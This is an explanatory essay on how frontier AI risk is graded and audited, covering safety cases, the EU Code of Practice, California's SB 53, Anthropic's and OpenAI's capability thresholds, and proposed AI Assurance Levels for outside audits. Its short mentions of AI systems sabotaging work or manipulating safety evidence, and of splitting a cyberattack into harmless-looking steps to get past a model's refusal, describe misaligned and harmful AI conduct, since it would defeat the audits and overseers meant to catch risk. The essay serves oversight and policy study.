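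They also propose a registry that keeps each approved version of a safety case. METR (2026) has already had to write separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, because the company was revising it. Without clear records, a reader could easily apply the review of one version to the conclusion of another.

The best argument for safety cases is that they show where claims lack support. In the February rating for automated research, a safety case would have listed the survey results as the direct support for "very low". It would not have improved those results, but a reviewer could have asked whether they were enough. Barrett and colleagues found with their cyber example that writing out an argument can lower the confidence people are willing to state.

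### What the law asks developers to state

The European Union goes further than the American states in asking for these missing parts. Companies can use its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though they may give the estimate as a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. They also have to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

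Companies then have to include a safety margin, which should allow for later improvements in the model, tests that did not bring out its full abilities, people getting around the safeguards, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The last item resembles Strigini's proposal to use the history of safety claims to judge how much to doubt new ones. When companies report on a model, they have to justify why its risks are acceptable, describe the margin and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The code therefore requires much of what an assurance claim contains, although it sets neither an acceptable probability nor a required degree of confidence.

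Anthropic's test of historical research problems shows how a margin could work. If the danger level is 85% and the company chooses a margin of 20 points, it has to act at 65%. Model 2 scored 62.8%, just below that level and 12.5 points above Mythos 5. Another improvement of the same size would bring the score to 75.3% and use up more than half the margin, so the company would have to decide in advance what to do at 65%.

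California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. It doesn't require them to state a probability, safety margin or degree of confidence. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

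SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic uses the term in its February report for much larger harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and deals with the legal definition in separate documents. A reader therefore can't use the report's ratings to judge the risk of an incident that kills 60 people.

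The same law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company publishes a limit of 1 in 10,000, a regulator can test it. Proving that "very low" was false would be much harder, so the law may give cautious lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

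## What graded levels for frontier AI measure

A developer that won't publish a probability can publish a grade instead. Anthropic began doing so in 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar safety frameworks. "Level 3" may describe the danger a system poses, the safeguards it must have, or the confidence a conclusion about it deserves, so it is not necessarily more exact than "very low".

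Suppose a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and so ranks high on a scale of danger. Its developer adds a filter to block such answers and keeps the model on well-guarded servers, so it also ranks high on a scale of safeguards. But if the only evidence for the filter is an afternoon of tests by the people who wrote it, the claim that it works ranks low on a scale of confidence. A month of attacks by outsiders could raise that confidence without any change to the model or the filter. If the outsiders broke the filter every day, their results would instead support high confidence that it doesn't work.

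In the current ISO definition, an integrity level is a grade of confidence, and the risk determines which grade a system needs. Each of the schemes for frontier AI includes only part of this definition.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, an AI Safety Level (ASL) such as ASL-3 could mean either how dangerous a model was or the safeguards it needed. In October 2024, Anthropic restricted the term to groups of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still tied these safeguards to danger by requiring a higher ASL for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

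Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and both depend on four thresholds. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

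| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What any developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new types of such weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | The same for well-resourced groups |
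| AI systems have enough access and ability to commit sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | The systems will not commit such sabotage |
| AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects and test alignment systematically | Neither users, employees nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

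The ASL-3 protections include programs that screen requests and answers, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures. Anthropic now uses ASLs only for protections that existing models have. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future abilities, so for those abilities it describes the argument a developer should make.

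The policy requires each of these arguments to be "strong" but doesn't specify a level of confidence. For automated research, the analysis of threats from AI must meet "very high evidentiary standards", partly because AI systems might have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It would like third parties to judge which arguments are adequate, a role close to that of the authority that defines integrity levels.

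A stronger commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says it rests on trust. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow.

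A level's requirements can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by any sophisticated insider. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the threshold for automated research. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI advances as much in one year as it would in two at the baseline rate. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a baseline year, the combined growth is ninefold. At double the pace, it is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, because the growth compounds.

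It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, because overall progress isn't accelerating.

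In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company wrote in a stock-market filing that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the first is about the company's rate of progress and the second is about a single model.

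A forecast is a sensible trigger, because benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97 by mid-July, just below the limit of two. Anthropic didn't let METR publish some of the material, including forecasts for future models. The public doesn't know how sure Anthropic is in its judgment that the threshold has been met.

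The consequences are also unclear. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and has important redactions. A model is highly capable if the company concludes that it crosses this threshold. Since Anthropic relied on future models, it's unclear from the wording whether any current model counts. Where the rule applies, at least one reviewer sees each section of the report almost in full, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The policy doesn't specify how confident the reviewers must be.

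### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI grades danger more directly. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented new kinds of risk. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

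For research on AI itself, a model is High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. One sign of a Critical model is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A company progressing three times as fast as before could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and remain well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently and from different baselines.

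OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an internal group advises on whether they do. The levels determine when a developer has to strengthen its safeguards, but, as with Anthropic's thresholds, they don't specify an acceptable probability of harm or how confident the developer must be that its safeguards are sufficient.

### Four levels of confidence in an audit

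Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels grade how much confidence an outside audit of a frontier AI company gives in the audit's conclusion. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote such audits. The institute's donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

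| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Test access to several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the internal workings of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence, selective use of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
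| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuously | Also tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, as far as the verification tools can reveal it | The hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools are sound, and nobody has a completely new way to cheat |

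Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

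According to the paper, METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report is among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's listed contributors work at METR, so this classification isn't independent. The classification also doesn't make Anthropic's "very low" or METR's "low" more precise, because an AAL grades only the audit.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The scale builds on a distinction from accounting. An accountant who gives limited assurance mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit, then reports finding nothing to suggest that the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant tests the records and controls much more thoroughly and gives an opinion that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and accountants don't normally attach a percentage to either kind.

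The examples in Brundage and colleagues follow this pattern. At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. Some professions wouldn't call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. AAL-4, "very high assurance", has no clear equivalent in accounting. Brundage and colleagues based it partly on the verification of arms control treaties, where inspectors have to assume that a government may cheat.

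Accountants also distinguish error from fraud. Much of the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors don't promise that much. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as catastrophic failures of auditing and want the limits of each AAL to be clear. An investor who reads "AAL-1" should know that the auditors would probably not have noticed a deliberate lie.

### What an audit of one product can miss

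An auditor can be right about a product and still give a misleading impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms:

- The auditors examine the company's best-behaved product. Its chatbot may have good safeguards while an internal research model with broader permissions has few.
- The configuration changes after the audit. The company may keep the same model but give it access to a new tool or relax a filter.
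- Components that are safe alone become dangerous together. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack, but a program could split the attack into harmless-looking steps and have the model carry out each one.
- The auditors check the wrong security boundary. The public service may be well protected while a thief can copy the model's weights from a training server and run it without any safeguards.

The scheme counters these errors by widening the audit at higher levels. AAL-1 covers one system, while at AAL-3 everything the company does is presumed to be in scope. At that level, auditors examine governance and computing hardware as well as models, partly because unexplained hardware use could reveal an undisclosed model.

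An AAL therefore measures scope as well as confidence. The narrow conclusion that a filter blocked a fixed set of 1,000 requests, reached after three weeks, could deserve more confidence than a broad conclusion about a whole company reached after three years. As with the Common Criteria's Evaluation Assurance Levels, a reader can learn little from the grade without knowing the claim.

### How long a conclusion lasts

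Changes in configuration are the main reason Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring. Suppose auditors are 95% confident in a conclusion when they finish, and the company then makes one change a week. If each change has an independent 2% chance of making the conclusion false, and nobody checks the changes, the confidence after 12 weeks is

0.95 × 0.98¹² = 0.75.

After half a year it is only 56%. A system card or audit report from the spring may therefore contain little information about the product people use in the autumn.

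Repeating the whole audit every week would be wasteful, so Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving things, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the behaviour and configuration of public systems. The audit's certificate would name the model version and safeguards it depends on, and auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate after a material change. Continuous monitoring might catch a fault like the eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards within days.

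It is hard to decide which changes are material, and nobody has agreed how large a change in ability should trigger a new audit. Counting every small update would keep the certificate suspended nearly all the time, while counting only new models would miss changes such as a relaxed filter. AI auditors would need observable limits like those that end the shutdown claim. One could be a limit on the share of harmful requests that get past the filter.

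### Whether these schemes do the work of integrity levels

An integrity level scheme starts from a risk, sets a claim and a degree of confidence in it, and lists the work that justifies that confidence. The schemes for frontier AI cover these steps together, but each covers only some of them.

| Scheme | What the grade describes | What determines the grade | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
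| Anthropic's ASLs (2026) | Safeguards on existing models | The protections in place | None stated |
| OpenAI's thresholds (2025) | What a model can do | Tests and expert judgement | None stated |
| AALs | Confidence in an audit's conclusion, and its scope | The audit's duration, access and methods | Depends on the level chosen |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE integrity levels | Confidence in a stated claim | The risk | Set by the authority for each level |

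A capability threshold could determine both the claim a developer has to support and the AAL of the audit. For example, a model that can help novices make a known biological weapon might require an AAL-2 audit of the claim that at most one in 10,000 expert attempts gets past the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues leave the choice of level largely open beyond their two recommendations, because it depends on many factors and there is little experience to go on.

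ISO/IEC/IEEE require a substantial body of experience before anyone defines integrity levels. Developers' own records suggest that they lack enough experience to define grades of danger. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In 2025, it had stopped promising to define tests for the next ASL in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its move from lists of safeguards to arguments resembles ISO's advice to use an assurance case where the risks are new. But an assurance case needs a precise claim, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require its arguments to state limits or a level of uncertainty.

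AALs come closer to meeting the condition because auditors have long experience in other industries. They already know how companies select favourable results and how dependence on a client can corrupt an audit. But few people have audited a frontier AI company, and nobody had completed an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit when Brundage and colleagues defined those levels.

The scheme also has no measurements linking the amount of audit work to the confidence it justifies. Auditors with more time and access plausibly make fewer mistakes, but nobody knows how many fewer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the 11-week study described earlier, shows why access alone may not be enough. The study covered only a few questions, but its use of internal data and staff interviews made it closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. METR still found that much of the redacted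 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.

A company could test its auditors with a form of error seeding, secretly planting faults such as a disabled filter or an unlisted internal model and checking whether the auditors find them. To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 90% of such faults, auditors would need to find 29 out of 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. With one fault per audit, the 29 audits would cost roughly $9 million to $17 million in total at AAL-1. Planting several faults in each audit would be cheaper, but the results would be less independent. The test also wouldn't measure how well auditors find faults that nobody thought to plant.

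### Adopting levels now or waiting

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades, and the risks may materialise before then. He therefore recommends that companies adopt rough practices early and revise them as they learn, much as they release and improve their products. He also argues that critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

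By that standard, the five versions of Anthropic's policy between February and July 2026 are a good sign. But frequent revision suits a company's internal plans better than it suits a grade that buyers use to compare suppliers, as they use SILs.

Brundage and colleagues add that many industries introduced outside scrutiny only after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval for new drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Early norms can also influence later laws, so waiting for perfect levels may leave lawmakers without useful vocabulary.

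The case for waiting is that a poor standard can do harm. Karnofsky accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher listed among the contributors to the AAL paper, says that broadening an evaluation from a model to a system and then to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. Higher AALs require this broadening, so auditors may see more of a company and still find it harder to say how safe it is.

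Demand for audits is growing before anyone has settled these questions. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording would cover anything from a three-week test to a three-year inspection. California passed laws that month on standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a group of experts was still due to advise on whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. One of the legislators behind the laws pointed to a conflict of interest, because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess.

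These gaps are a good reason to use AALs now as labels. If every audit report stated its level, scope and assumptions, readers could at least tell the three-week test from the three-year inspection, even without a claim about how often audits at each level are wrong.

Using the levels to grant permission requires much more. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for mandatory outside testing and for regulators who could block releases and even internal training. Such a regulator could stop a model because an AAL-1 audit found a dangerous ability. A clean AAL-1 report is much weaker grounds for approval, since the auditors would probably have missed an ability that takes skill to bring out or that the company was hiding.
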